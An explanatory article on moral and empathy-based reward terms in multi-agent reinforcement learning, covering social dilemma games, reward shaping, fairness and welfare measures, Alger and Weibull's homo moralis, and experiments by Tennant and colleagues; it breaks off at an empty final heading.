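# Moral rewards and empathy-based rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

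## Social dilemmas, learning agents and added reward terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent's environment returns after each action. When several agents share an environment and each maximises its own reward, they often end up worse off than they need to be, because actions that benefit one agent can harm the group. One response is to add a term to the reward from the environment, called the game reward. The added term may be a moral reward, which scores an agent's conduct or its results against an ethical standard, or it may give weight to how other agents fare. Both kinds of term can produce cooperation where agents that learn from the game reward alone fail to cooperate.

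### How an agent learns

The usual model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one complete run of the task), usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away counts γ^k as much as one received now. A learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high expected return.

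With several agents, this becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, in which the next state and every agent's reward depend on the actions all agents take at once. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) describes it as a Markov decision process combined with a matrix game, which has a single state and a table of payoffs for each combination of moves. Because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, the standard substitute for a single best policy is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. This definition does not guarantee that an equilibrium is good for any of the agents.

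Most of the experiments in this field use independent learners. Each agent runs its own learning algorithm and in effect treats the other agents as part of the environment, although they are learning too and so keep changing. A simple algorithm of this kind is Q-learning, which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use for two-player games. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it corrects the entry:

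$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just found and what it expected, and the learning rate η (0.01 in these experiments) sets how much of that difference is added to the table entry. The agent acts at random early on to explore, and later takes the action with the highest value. Games with large maps need neural networks in place of the table. These are often trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected and limits how much the policy changes in one update.

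### Why selfish learners defect

In a social dilemma, each player chooses between cooperating and defecting, and the choice that benefits the individual harms the group. Tennant and colleagues use three classic two-player dilemmas. The table shows one player's payoff for each combination of its own move and its partner's.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
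|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If the partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average, and defecting earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Defecting therefore earns one point more for any value of p. Two independent learners that start by playing at random average 2.5 points each per round. Both learn to defect and settle at 2 points each, although they would each earn 3 if both cooperated. Neither has a reason to switch back, because cooperating against a defector earns only 1.

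In the other two games, cooperation is sometimes the better move. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare alone. By the same calculation, cooperation is better whenever p is above one half, and a player defects out of fear that its partner will. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, cooperation is better when p is below one half, because somebody has to volunteer and each player would rather the other did. The motive for defecting there is greed, while players have both motives in the Prisoner's Dilemma. All three games allow exploitation, in which one agent gains by defecting against another that cooperates.

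Tennant and colleagues have their agents play 10,000 rounds in a row, with the previous pair of moves as the state. This repetition complicates the argument. Against a partner that copies one's last move (Tit-for-Tat), constant cooperation earns 3 a round, while constant defection earns 4 once and 2 from then on, so an agent with a discount factor γ above one half does better to cooperate. This holds only if the partner already plays that way. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones. Independent learners tend to find the bad ones. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) reports that naive learners typically converge to inferior outcomes even in the simplest social dilemmas.

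### Dilemmas played out over many steps

In most real dilemmas, cooperating is a long course of action that an agent must first learn to carry out, rather than a single action as in a matrix game. A sequential social dilemma captures this in a Markov game where the individually best policies leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, state the conditions for any number of players. Everyone must do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, and better than a lone cooperator among defectors. Defecting must also earn a higher reward than cooperating, either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). The Prisoner's Dilemma meets all these conditions, including both fear and greed, with payoffs of 4 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation,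 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone.

Three sequential games recur in the experiments, and they ask for different things.

**Escape Room**, introduced by Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, is a game in which some agents must volunteer to pull a lever so that others can leave through a door. The door opens only if M of the N agents pull the lever, and an agent that then leaves earns 10. Pulling gives a reward of −1, as does any change of position while too few agents are pulling. The highest possible total reward is 9 with two agents and one puller, and 8 with three agents and two pullers. Yang and colleagues found that independent learners either stayed where they were or went to the closed door, and their total reward was negative.

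*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a variant in which the only penalty is 1 for pulling the lever. At each of at most five steps, an agent chooses to stay, pull or stand at the door. If at least half the group pulls in the same step, every agent at the door earns 10. A group of five needs three pullers, so the best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. A selfish agent never gains from pulling, and the paper's plain PPO agents ended with a total of about zero. Even the best outcome is unequal, with two agents gaining 10 each and three losing 1 each.

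In **Clean Up**, agents on a grid get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field fed by a river that fills with waste. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, waste appears with probability 0.5 at every step until it covers 40% of the river. Apple growth falls in proportion as the waste builds up, and stops when the waste reaches 40%. Each episode starts at that level, so no agent can eat until one cleans the river, and cleaning earns no reward. This is a public goods problem because agents who stay in the field benefit from the work of those who clean. On a map of 25 by 18 cells with five agents and 1,000 steps, the plain PPO agents of Mohamed and colleagues gathered 248 apples in total, while the most productive learners with an added social reward term gathered about 1,500.

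**Commons Harvest** asks for restraint. Apples are again worth 1 each, but here they regrow only near other apples. Hughes and colleagues set the chance that an empty cell regrows its apple at 0.05 per step if three or more apples remain within two cells, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains and zero if none does. A well-stocked patch therefore replaces an apple in about 20 steps and a nearly bare one in about 200, while a stripped patch is dead until the episode ends. Each agent gains at once from the apple in front of it, and the loss falls later on everyone. Agents also carry a beam that costs the user 1 and its target 50. It serves as a means of punishment, or simply as a weapon. (Hughes and colleagues put the same beam in Clean Up.)

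Hughes and colleagues tested whether the two apple games are social dilemmas, since this isn't obvious from the rules alone. They forced some agents to cooperate in Commons Harvest by barring them from picking apples in sparse areas, and forced some to free-ride in Clean Up by removing their ability to clean. They then trained the agents and plotted the payoffs to cooperators and defectors against the number of other cooperators. The curves met the conditions for a social dilemma in both games.

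### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added terms to rewards, a practice called reward shaping. The name now covers two projects with opposite aims.

The older use of added reward terms is to speed up learning without changing the final behaviour. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes an agent that trains on R + F, the task reward plus a guiding term, but is still judged by R alone. A carelessly designed F can change what the agent learns to do. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

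Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which added terms are safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at every move:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is harmless because the intermediate potentials cancel when the discounted added rewards are summed over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the first move's γΦ(s₁). If the potential of the final state is set to zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same constant, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also sets out, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. A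 cyclist riding in a circle under such a scheme loses on the far side what it gained on the near side. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added term that lacks this form can make a worse policy come out best, though their result also allows the whole reward to be multiplied by a positive constant. The guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed during training.

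Lu and colleagues extended the theorem to many players. If every agent's added term has the potential form, the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original, whereas terms of any other form can change them. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one state, so F is the same whichever move a player makes and cannot make cooperation more attractive. In the repeated game, a designer could give a high potential to the state in which both players have just cooperated, but the agents would lose the bonus when they left that state, and permanent mutual defection would remain an equilibrium. Potential-based shaping can still influence which of several equilibria the learners reach, by steering their early exploration. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) uses it in roughly this way. Although the paper calls the method "social reward shaping", it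 belongs to the first project rather than the second.

The second project sets out to change the behaviour. Willis and colleagues use "reward shaping" in this sense, for intrinsic rewards that a designer adds to the game reward in order to encourage certain conduct. Agent i then learns from

$$u_i = r_i + F_i$$

where r_i is its game reward and F_i is a moral or empathic term. (Some experiments go further and put a moral reward in place of the game reward.) Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth exactly one extra point, so a term that takes away more than one point for each defection makes cooperation the better move against any partner, and mutual defection stops being an equilibrium. By the standard of Ng and colleagues this is a shaping bug. Here it is the purpose.

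Willis and colleagues object that such reward terms rely on an innate disposition in the agents, which a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt. The objection is strongest when separate owners build the agents, because each would prefer the other owners' agents to be the generous ones. It matters less when one designer builds the whole group.

### Measuring what a group achieves

When a term is added to agents' rewards, a high total reward is poor evidence that the group is doing well. An agent that earns a bonus for kind acts, for example, can collect many bonuses while its group starves. Researchers therefore compute outcomes from the game rewards alone. They also need several measures, because no single number adequately describes a group whose members' interests partly conflict, as Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) argue in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model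 of common-pool resource appropriation*.

In a group of N agents, let R_i be the return of agent i, the undiscounted sum of its game rewards over an episode. The collective return is the sum of all the R_i. Perolat and colleagues divide it by the length of the episode and also call it efficiency. The lowest return is the smallest R_i, that of the worst-off agent.

Equality starts from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality built from the differences between all pairs:

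$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2(N-1)\sum_i R_i}$$

Equality is 1 when all returns are the same and 0 when one agent has everything. Perolat and colleagues, and later Hughes and colleagues, use N where this formula has N − 1. In their version, equality is 1/N when one agent has everything, or 0.5 with two agents, so equality figures from different papers are not always comparable. Neither version works properly when returns are negative. For example, the best outcome of two-player Escape Room gives one agent 10 and the other −1, and its equality under the N − 1 formula is −0.22.

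Nash welfare combines output and balance in one figure. Mohamed and colleagues compute it as a geometric mean:

$$NW = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\big(1 + \max(R_i + c,\,0)\big)\Big) - 1$$

The constant c is zero except in Escape Room. When c is zero and no return is negative, the formula is equivalent to adding 1 to each return, multiplying the results, taking the N-th root and subtracting 1. For returns of 20 and 0, this gives √(21 × 1) − 1, or about 3.6. The table compares this case with two other possible outcomes for a pair of agents.

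| Returns | Collective return | Equality | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 14 and 8 | 22 | 0.73 | 8 | 10.6 |

Collective return is the same for the first two pairs, even though one of them leaves an agent with nothing. The third pair has higher output and Nash welfare than an even split, but less equality and a smaller lowest return. Which pair is best is a moral question, and choosing a measure partly answers it.

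In Escape Room, where some agents must lose a point, Mohamed and colleagues set c to 5 so that the logarithm stays defined. This moves the zero point, so a group that does nothing scores 5. The best possible total of 17, with two agents at 10 and three at −1, scores 6.96, while the same total shared evenly would score 8.4.

Agents in that game can share equally only by taking turns, and whether a measure detects this depends on whether payoffs are combined before or after it is computed. Mohamed and colleagues first average each agent's return over many episodes, so agents that alternate at the lever count as equals. Tennant and colleagues compute equality and the minimum payoff in each round and then add up the results. If two Prisoner's Dilemma players take turns exploiting each other, earning 4 and 1 in one round and 1 and 4 in the next, they finish with 5 points each, but each round has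 an equality of only 0.4 and a minimum of 1.

Sustainability, the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, matters mainly in Commons Harvest. A higher figure means that agents left apples for later. Steady picking through a 1,000-step episode would give about 500. Mohamed and colleagues' plain PPO agents scored 46 because the seven of them stripped most of the map almost at once. They finished with 211 apples in total, about 30 each.

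## How moral terms differ from weights on other agents' outcomes

A designer who adds a term to an agent's game reward may want the agent to give weight to other agents' outcomes or to meet an ethical standard. The two aims often produce the same behaviour, and some formulas serve both equally well.

An **empathy-based reward** adds other agents' outcomes to the agent's own. In the simplest version, agent i learns from

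$$u_i = r_i + w \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

where w is the empathic weight. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 a point for someone else is worth as much to it as a point of its own. A negative weight makes it spiteful. Economists call an agent with a positive weight an altruist. The weight can also differ from one partner to another, which turns out to matter a good deal.

A **moral reward** comes from an ethical standard, such as a norm, a virtue or a principle of welfare. Moral rewards have no general formula because these standards differ. For example, Tennant and colleagues use a "kindness" reward that gives an agent a fixed bonus ξ for cooperating, whatever its partner does. They also use an equality reward that applies the equality measure from the previous section to each round. For two players, this measure is 1 − |r_i − r_j|/(r_i + r_j).

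"Empathy" is a loose name for a weight on another agent's outcomes. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson defines empathic concern as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need" and altruistic motivation as a state whose ultimate goal is to increase the other's welfare. An empathic weight reproduces that goal but not the emotion. It also doesn't account for need, since a point for a rich partner counts as much as a point for a starving one.

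### Acts, comparisons and information

In practice, the rewards differ in whether the term depends on acts or outcomes, whether it compares agents' outcomes or adds them up, and what the agent has to know about others.

Suppose an agent in Escape Room pulls the lever, but too few others do and the door stays shut. The agent would still receive a bonus for pulling, because the bonus depends on the act, but an empathic weight on other agents' outcomes would add nothing, because nobody gained. Act-based rewards are therefore easier to learn from, since they arrive immediately and don't depend on what others do, but an agent can earn them without doing any good.

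Because an equality reward compares agents' outcomes, it can favour an outcome that is worse for everybody. Suppose an agent can choose between an outcome of 10 for itself and 14 for its partner, and an outcome of 9 each. With any positive empathic weight, it prefers the first, because both agents earn more. The equality reward is 0.83 for the first outcome and 1 for the second, so an agent that learns from this reward alone chooses the second, where it earns one point less and its partner five less. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it can't happen with a positive empathic weight.

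Empathic weights and fairness terms both require the other agents' rewards, which may be hidden. A kindness bonus does not, but somebody has to specify which acts are kind. In a matrix game the moves are already labelled, but in Commons Harvest, whether picking an apple counts as defecting depends on how many apples remain nearby, so the designer has to understand the game well enough to decide when it does.

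| Added term | Depends on | Use of others' rewards | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic weight | Outcomes | Adds them | Others' rewards |
| Utilitarian reward | Outcomes | Adds them | Others' rewards |
| Inequity aversion | Outcomes | Compares them with its own | Others' rewards |
| Equality reward | Outcomes | Compares them with its own | Others' rewards |
| Kindness bonus | Own act | None | Which acts count as kind |
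| Penalty for betraying a cooperator | Own act and partner's last act | None | Partner's last act, and which acts count as cooperating |

Empathic weights all share the same properties in the table, while moral rewards vary across the whole table. Calling a term "moral" identifies where it comes from but doesn't determine how it works.

### One Prisoner's Dilemma under several rewards

The table shows what a player receives under each reward function for each of the four outcomes of the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma. The equality and kindness rewards replace the game reward here, as they do for Tennant and colleagues, who set ξ to 5.

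| Reward | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Own plus w times partner's | 3 + 3w | 1 + 4w | 4 + w | 2 + 2w |
| Inequity aversion | 3 | 1 − 3α | 4 − 3β | 2 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

**Empathic weight.** Defecting gives a player 1 more point and its partner 2 fewer, whatever the partner does. An empathic agent counts its partner's loss as 2w, so cooperation is the better move against any partner once w exceeds 1/2. In the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma, defecting has the same effect on both players wherever a selfish player would want to defect, so the threshold is 1/2 there too. Some papers use weights that sum to one, (1 − v)r_i + v·r_j. This describes the same agent when w = v/(1 − v), so the threshold for v is 1/3. Weights from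 different papers are therefore comparable only when they are on the same scale.

In a repeated game, a larger weight on the other player's payoff doesn't always help cooperation. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, examine a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 10 for defecting alone, 6 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Patient selfish players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after a single defection. If both players instead put a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 9 to each, defecting alone 10, cooperating alone 5 and mutual defection 3. Each is tempted to defect against a cooperator but prefers to cooperate against a defector, so neither can credibly threaten to punish. For weights between 1/4 and 2/3, this threat fails however patient the players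 are. Above 2/3, they need no threat to cooperate. In the dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, there is no such interval because both limits are 1/2.

**Inequity aversion.** This fairness term penalises an agent by α for each point it is behind its partner and by β for each point it is ahead:

$$u_i = r_i - \alpha\,\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \beta\,\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

Against a cooperator, defecting puts the agent three points ahead and is worth 4 − 3β, which is less than the 3 it gets by cooperating when β exceeds 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating puts it three points behind and is worth 1 − 3α, which is always less than the 2 it gets by defecting. So when β exceeds 1/3, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, and the game is in effect a Stag Hunt.

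Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperation is the better move only when p is above (1 + 3α)/(3α + 3β). With β = 1/2 and α = 0, that means two thirds. Raising α to 1 pushes it to eight ninths, because the agent now minds being the one who loses out. A partner that is still exploring at random cooperates half the time, and against such a partner β has to exceed α by more than 2/3 before cooperation pays. (Later versions of the term track inequality over time, which changes how it works in long games.)

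**Equality.** Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 1, the maximum, and the two unequal outcomes score 0.4, so the agent's best move is to copy its partner. Two agents that always defect get the maximum score, although each would earn 3 in game reward instead of 2 if both cooperated. Adding the equality score to the game reward, instead of using it alone, makes mutual cooperation score higher than mutual defection, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If the equality score is multiplied by a factor λ, cooperating with a cooperator beats defecting when λ is above 5/3, but no positive λ makes cooperating with a defector better than defecting.

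The **kindness** reward is 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so cooperation is dominant in this game and any other. The drawback is that the agent keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, receiving a moral reward of 5 while its game reward stays at 1.

### Cases on the boundary

Tennant and colleagues class their utilitarian reward as a moral reward. It is the sum of the two players' game rewards, which is also what the empathic formula gives when w, the weight on the other player's reward, is 1. An agent trained on it receives the same reward under either description, so neither label fits the agent better than the other.

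Utilitarian rewards and empathic weights can differ in which other agents they count, but this difference appears only with three or more agents. A utilitarian standard gives every affected agent a weight of 1, while an empathic weight can take any value and vary between partners. Suppose an act leaves the agent's own reward unchanged, gives a friend 2 points and takes 3 from a stranger. An agent with a weight of 1 on the friend and 0 on the stranger does it, for a gain of 2, while a utilitarian agent refuses because the total falls by 1.

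Inequity aversion is harder to place. It expresses a standard of fair distribution, which makes it a moral term, yet it depends only on outcomes and needs the partner's reward. Rearranging the formula shows how close it is to an empathic weight. When the agent is ahead, its reward is

$$(1-\beta)\,r_i + \beta\,r_j$$

and when it is behind, its reward is

$$(1+\alpha)\,r_i - \alpha\,r_j$$

An inequity-averse agent is thus generous when it is ahead (for β between 0 and 1) and spiteful when it is behind. The threshold β = 1/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the same as the empathic threshold when the weights on the agent's own outcome and its partner's are scaled to add up to one. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because an agent that cooperates against a defector falls behind, and then counts its partner's gain as a loss. The two families therefore differ in whether the weight on the partner's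 outcome depends on how that outcome compares with the agent's own. An empathic weight stays the same whether the partner is richer or poorer.

### Agents that ask what would happen if everyone did the same

All the outcome-based rewards so far are functions of the payoffs that the agents actually receive. The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a moral agent whose reward depends partly on payoffs that nobody receives. If π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against a partner who plays y, their *homo moralis* maximises

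$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

The first part of the formula is the agent's actual payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted exactly as it does. Neither part includes the partner's payoff. The degree of morality, κ, ranges from 0 to 1 and sets the balance between the two parts. An agent with κ = 0 is the selfish agent of standard economics. Alger and Weibull call an agent with κ = 1 *homo kantiensis*, after Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will everybody to follow. Unlike altruists and inequity-averse agents, it picks the same strategy whatever it expects its partner to do.

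Alger and Weibull derived this formula, rather than choosing it for its moral appeal, by asking which preferences natural selection would favour among people who cannot see each other's preferences. The stable κ equals the degree to which carriers of a new trait meet one another rather than outsiders. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1/2 between siblings. For artificial agents, the designer chooses κ. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula as a target for training language models.

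In the table's Prisoner's Dilemma, a moralist values cooperating against a defector at 1 + 2κ and defecting against a cooperator at 4 − 2κ. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 2. Whatever the partner does, a moralist values cooperating 2κ − 1 more than defecting, and an altruist values it 2w − 1 more. The two agents therefore behave identically in this game when κ = w, so its results can't show which motive works better.

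That result depends on the payoffs. When an altruist considers defecting against a cooperator, it counts what its partner would lose, while a moralist counts what it would lose itself if its partner defected too. Alger and Weibull show that the thresholds differ when these two losses differ. With payoffs of 10 for defecting alone, 8 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for altruists when w is at least 1/4 and for moralists when κ is at least 1/3. They also find that in a public goods game where each player chooses how much to contribute, altruists and moralists with the same weight contribute the same amount.

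Moralists and altruists may share one equilibrium but differ in others. In Alger and Weibull's Prisoner's Dilemma example, the payoffs are 7, 5, 3 and 2. By their formula, two moralists with κ = 1/2 each cooperate with probability 2/3. This is also an equilibrium for two altruists with w = 1/2, but they have others in which one always defects and the other always cooperates. Those are not equilibria for the moralists, because a moralist's best response to a constant cooperator is to cooperate half the time. A Q-learner that always takes its highest-valued move could not carry out the moralists' solution, because it can't play a fixed mixture of moves.

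The difference between the two motives is clearest in coordination games. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ, and both currently choose B. For an altruist who puts weight w on the partner's payoff, staying with B is worth 1 + w, while switching to A alone is worth 0 because neither player gets anything. Increasing w only strengthens the case for B, so no weight on the partner's outcome, however large, would lead the altruist to switch.

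A moralist values B at 1 and A at 2κ, because A would yield 2 if the partner also chose it. The moralist switches to A when κ exceeds 1/2. Alger and Weibull prove that, for any number of players with the same κ, the worse convention survives only if κ is no greater than the ratio of the worse payoff to the better one, which is 1/2 here.

If nobody follows the moralist's switch to A, both players get nothing in the two-player game, and each of the others loses a match in a larger group. With enough players, though, the switch can spread. If the payoffs per match are again 2 and 1, Alger and Weibull's formula implies that a selfish player moves to A when a third of the others have done so. A player with κ = 1/4 moves at 22%, and one with κ above 1/2 moves even if nobody else has. If more than a third of a large population has κ above 1/2, the selfish players end up at A as well. An altruist,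 by contrast, would stay at B with the selfish players, and its behavior would be indistinguishable from theirs.

A moral agent can leave its partner worse off than a selfish agent would, as in an example that Alger and Weibull credit to the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each choose to take or yield. If they make the same choice, both get nothing. If their choices differ, the one who takes gets 2 and the one who yields gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everybody takes, so everybody earns nothing. A selfish visitor yields, earning 1 and giving the local partner 2, and a full altruist does the same. A fully moral visitor (*Homo kantiensis*) chooses the strategy that would be best if both players used it, which is to take half the time and yield half the time. The visitor then averages 0.5 and the partner 1, so both are worse off than if the visitor were selfish.

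Identical behaviour is the wrong ideal when a task needs different agents to do different things. In Escape Room, for example, nobody leaves if all the agents pull the lever or if they all stand at the door. Alger and Weibull propose a public lottery that assigns the two roles before play. Everyone can then follow the same rule, such as "take if drawn first, yield if drawn second", which raises the average payoff between two such moralists from 0.75 to 1.5.

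The formula also requires a *homo moralis* agent to know what its own payoff would be if everyone adopted its strategy, though the agent doesn't need to see its partner's reward. In a matrix game, it can read this payoff from the table. In Clean Up, episodes where everyone uses its strategy may never occur, so the agent would need a model of the game or a way to simulate copies of itself.

### When compassion and justice conflict

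People often have both kinds of motive, which can compete, as Batson's research group showed in two experiments in 1995. In one, participants acted as supervisors who assigned workers to tasks. Some supervisors heard from a worker about a personal need, and the researchers led some of these supervisors to feel empathy for that worker. In the other experiment, participants could move a child named Sheri Summers into a group that would receive help immediately.

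Participants whom the researchers had not led to feel empathy tended to follow a principle of justice. Those who felt empathy were significantly more likely to break it in favour of the person they felt for. In the task experiment, those who showed this partiality agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral. Empathy had evidently outweighed their standard of fairness without changing it. This is a reason to model empathy and fairness as separate reward terms, each with its own weight, instead of expecting one to produce the other.

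Later studies of empathy and generosity have had mixed results. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The participants in *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* split the money about equally under ordinary conditions, but were willing to give away over 70% of it after an exercise that induced empathy with a suffering recipient. So empathy can also override an equal split at the giver's own expense. *Experimentally Induced Empathy has no Impact on Generosity* reports that a similar exercise made 474 people feel more empathy but did not change how they divided 10 euros. However, they could choose only between keeping 8 euros and keeping 5, so the study could not have detected generosity beyond an equal split.

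Empathy can also support a sense of justice. In *From injustice to action*, people more disposed to empathy saw more injustice in unequal situations (466 participants), and a second study that manipulated empathy extended the finding (406 participants). In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2017) concede that spontaneous empathy favours people who are close by and cannot extend to large numbers of people. They argue that reason can partly correct this, because imagining what another person feels is to some extent voluntary.

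None of these experiments involved artificial agents, and a reward weight doesn't automatically favour the nearest sufferer, but unequal weights can still produce favouritism. Suppose an agent can give 5 points to a neighbour or 8 to a distant agent. With weights of 1 and 0.5, it helps the neighbour, since 5 is more than 4. With equal positive weights, it helps the distant agent. Equal weights prevent favouritism but don't ensure a fair distribution. An equally weighted agent would still give 10 points to one agent rather than 4 each to two, and changing that choice would require a fairness term.

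Unequal weights can also arise without anyone choosing them. If an agent can observe only the rewards of nearby agents, agents further away have an effective weight of zero, even if the designer assigned the same w to all of them.

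## Rewards built from ethical theories

Consequentialists judge whether an act is right by its results, deontologists by whether it respects a duty, and virtue ethicists by the character it expresses. Tennant and colleagues turned each view into a reward function, then had agents with these rewards play one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

### Five moral rewards

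In the table, r_i and r_j are the game rewards of the agent and its partner in the current round.

| Agent | Moral reward in each round | Ethical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | r_i + r_j | Results for both players |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | A social norm |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between r_i and r_j, divided by their sum | A virtue that concerns results |
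| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, 0 for defecting | A virtue that concerns acts |
| Mixed | β times the equality reward, plus (1 − β) for cooperating | Both virtues |

The deontological agent follows a norm of conditional cooperation, which forbids defecting against someone who has just cooperated. Tennant and colleagues chose the value 5 because it is about as large as the highest payoff in any of the games. In the mixed reward, they scale kindness down from 5 to 1 to match the range of equality, and set β to 0.5.

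All five rewards replace the game reward. The utilitarian and equality rewards still depend on the game's payoffs, but the deontological and kindness rewards do not.

Replacing the game reward with a moral reward matters most for the deontological agent. If its partner always defects, the norm against defecting on a cooperator never applies, so both moves earn a moral reward of 0. If the designer instead added the penalty to the game reward, the agent would earn 2 by defecting against this partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 by cooperating, so it would defect. Against a partner that had just cooperated, the penalty of 5 would still outweigh the one point gained by defecting, so it would cooperate. This behavior is close to Tit-for-Tat. Tennant and colleagues leave mixtures of selfish and moral objectives to future work.

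### What the moral agents learned

Tennant and colleagues paired the five moral agents and a selfish one in every combination. Each pair played 10,000 rounds of a game in each of 100 runs with different random seeds. The agents used tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9. All table entries started at 0, and the share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to 0%.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another. The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone and exploited these four in all 100 runs. Only the equality agent avoided exploitation, because it also defected.

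For three of the four cooperators, this follows from the reward. Cooperating is the better move against any partner under both the kindness and the utilitarian reward. Against a defector, the mixed agent gets 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting.

The deontological agent always cooperates with a defector, which must be because of how the program breaks ties rather than because of the reward. The agent's two table entries for this situation start at 0, and every update leaves them there. If the program broke ties at random, the agent would defect against defectors about half the time.

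Equality agents did worse. When two of them played each other, they ended in mutual defection in half the runs, and they learned to exploit the four cooperators in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues trace this to slow learning, because longer runs gradually led to full cooperation. Slow learning explains the exploitation well, since exploitation scores poorly on equality, but it explains the mutual defection less well. Mutual defection already earns the maximum score, so something other than the reward must have drawn the agents towards cooperation in the longer runs.

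Moral agents fared better in the other two games. The selfish agent cooperated with the four cooperators in over 40% of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma and over 55% in the Stag Hunt. These figures also show that learning had not settled. Against a constant cooperator, a selfish player earns most by defecting in the Volunteer's Dilemma and by cooperating in the Stag Hunt (5 rather than 4 in both cases). Yet in each game the selfish agent ended up with the worse move in roughly four runs out of ten.

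Any pairing of the four cooperators achieved the best collective return, equality and minimum payoff in all three games. The equality agents achieved less equality than any of them. Rewarding an outcome directly therefore worked less well than rewarding the act that produces it, at least over 10,000 rounds.

The mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent, and the equality part of its reward did not protect it from exploitation. Tennant and colleagues found that only a very high β makes it defensive. Under the formula, defecting against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns more than cooperating only when β exceeds 0.625.

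### Computing how much morality should count

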